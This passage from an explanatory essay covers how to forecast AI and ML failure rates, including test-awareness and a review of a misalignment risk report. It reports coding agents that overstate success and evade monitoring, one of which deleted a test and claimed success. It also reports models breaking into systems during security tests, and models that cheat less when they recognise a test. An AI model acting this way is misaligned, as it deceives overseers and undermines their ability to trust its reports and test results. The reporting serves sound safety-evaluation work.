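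This improves on counting failures because the test yields information even when nothing goes wrong. But the experiments extended over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue that far, but checking it would take too many queries. The method also needs randomness in the output. The pedestrian detector gives the same result every time it sees a given image, so it has no elicitation probability to measure. Its scores might serve instead if misses tended to score just below the threshold, but they would not help predict the cases where it confidently misses a person.

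### New uses, attackers and new versions

All these forecasts assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tests. If only the proportions of different groups change, engineers can correct for it. A carmaker that has recorded separate miss rates for wheelchair users at dusk and for everyone else can recalculate the overall rate for any town. It can't do this if the groups themselves change, for instance because a new design of wheelchair becomes popular. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously during use and watching for sudden changes.

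The best tests of a language model come from real use. Jones and colleagues propose building test sets from past queries or from a trial with a small number of users, though they note that neither allows for changes over time. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. With this many sessions, the sampling error on a 2% rate is only about 0.3 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether other users' sessions resemble these, which came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work.

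Even counting past failures can be difficult. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find out how often its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million does not give a useful failure rate, because many of those runs were unrelated to security. A forecast needs a count of the times a model had the opportunity to break in.

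Attackers make the operational profile nearly useless. Suppose a model fails on one random query in a million. Someone who finds one of the failing queries can send it a thousand times or publish it for others to use. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Developers can instead search for failing inputs, which is a good way to find faults but gives a poor estimate of how often they will become active, because the search may turn up inputs that would never occur in practice or miss those an attacker would find.

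Updates are a problem even when use stays the same. Suppose the carmaker's fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a day. It would need 46 days without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. If the supplier delivers a retrained detector every month, no version stays on the road long enough. An earlier version's record is still relevant, but only as evidence about a similar product, and the carmaker has to judge how similar it is.

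### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. This creates a different kind of sampling problem, because the test inputs contain signs of testing that are absent in ordinary use. Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded in tests and in real use when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models made good decisions less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it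 the test's true purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

Tests may make a model look better than it is, so developers can't assume that the results give a cautious forecast. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Someone who used the lower figure to forecast 1,000 similar tasks without that line would expect 70 cases of cheating instead of 340. This was a quick study of a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

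For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line had made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that often kept cheating when they were obviously in a test. A correction factor measured on one version can therefore be badly wrong for the next, and the results at OpenAI suggest that it may even shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

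Developers could at least measure how much awareness of being tested changes each new model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published how often this awareness affects behavior but not how large the effect is. Reviewers with access to the model's internal state judged that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters can't tell from either figure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

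### A claim of low risk

The failures that worry AI developers most would be too harmful to let happen and count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior in general. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarial training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior.

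In the terms of conservative Bayesian inference, this is an argument for a high c, where the fault is one especially dangerous disposition. An aircraft engineer bases c on a detailed understanding of the design. Anthropic has to rely more on tests and the history of similar models, and it lists reasons why these might mislead it. Models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which corresponds to a dormant fault, may also be harder to find than expected.

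METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

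Passing a test is informative only if a faulty model would probably have failed it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous disposition. If the test would expose such a disposition half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the test would expose it only a tenth of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. Repeating the test would not help much if the model recognized every repetition as a test.

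Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Their judgment is therefore not an independent measurement of the risk. It also depends on a limit that developers are working to remove, so a more capable model would need a new argument even if it passed all the same tests.
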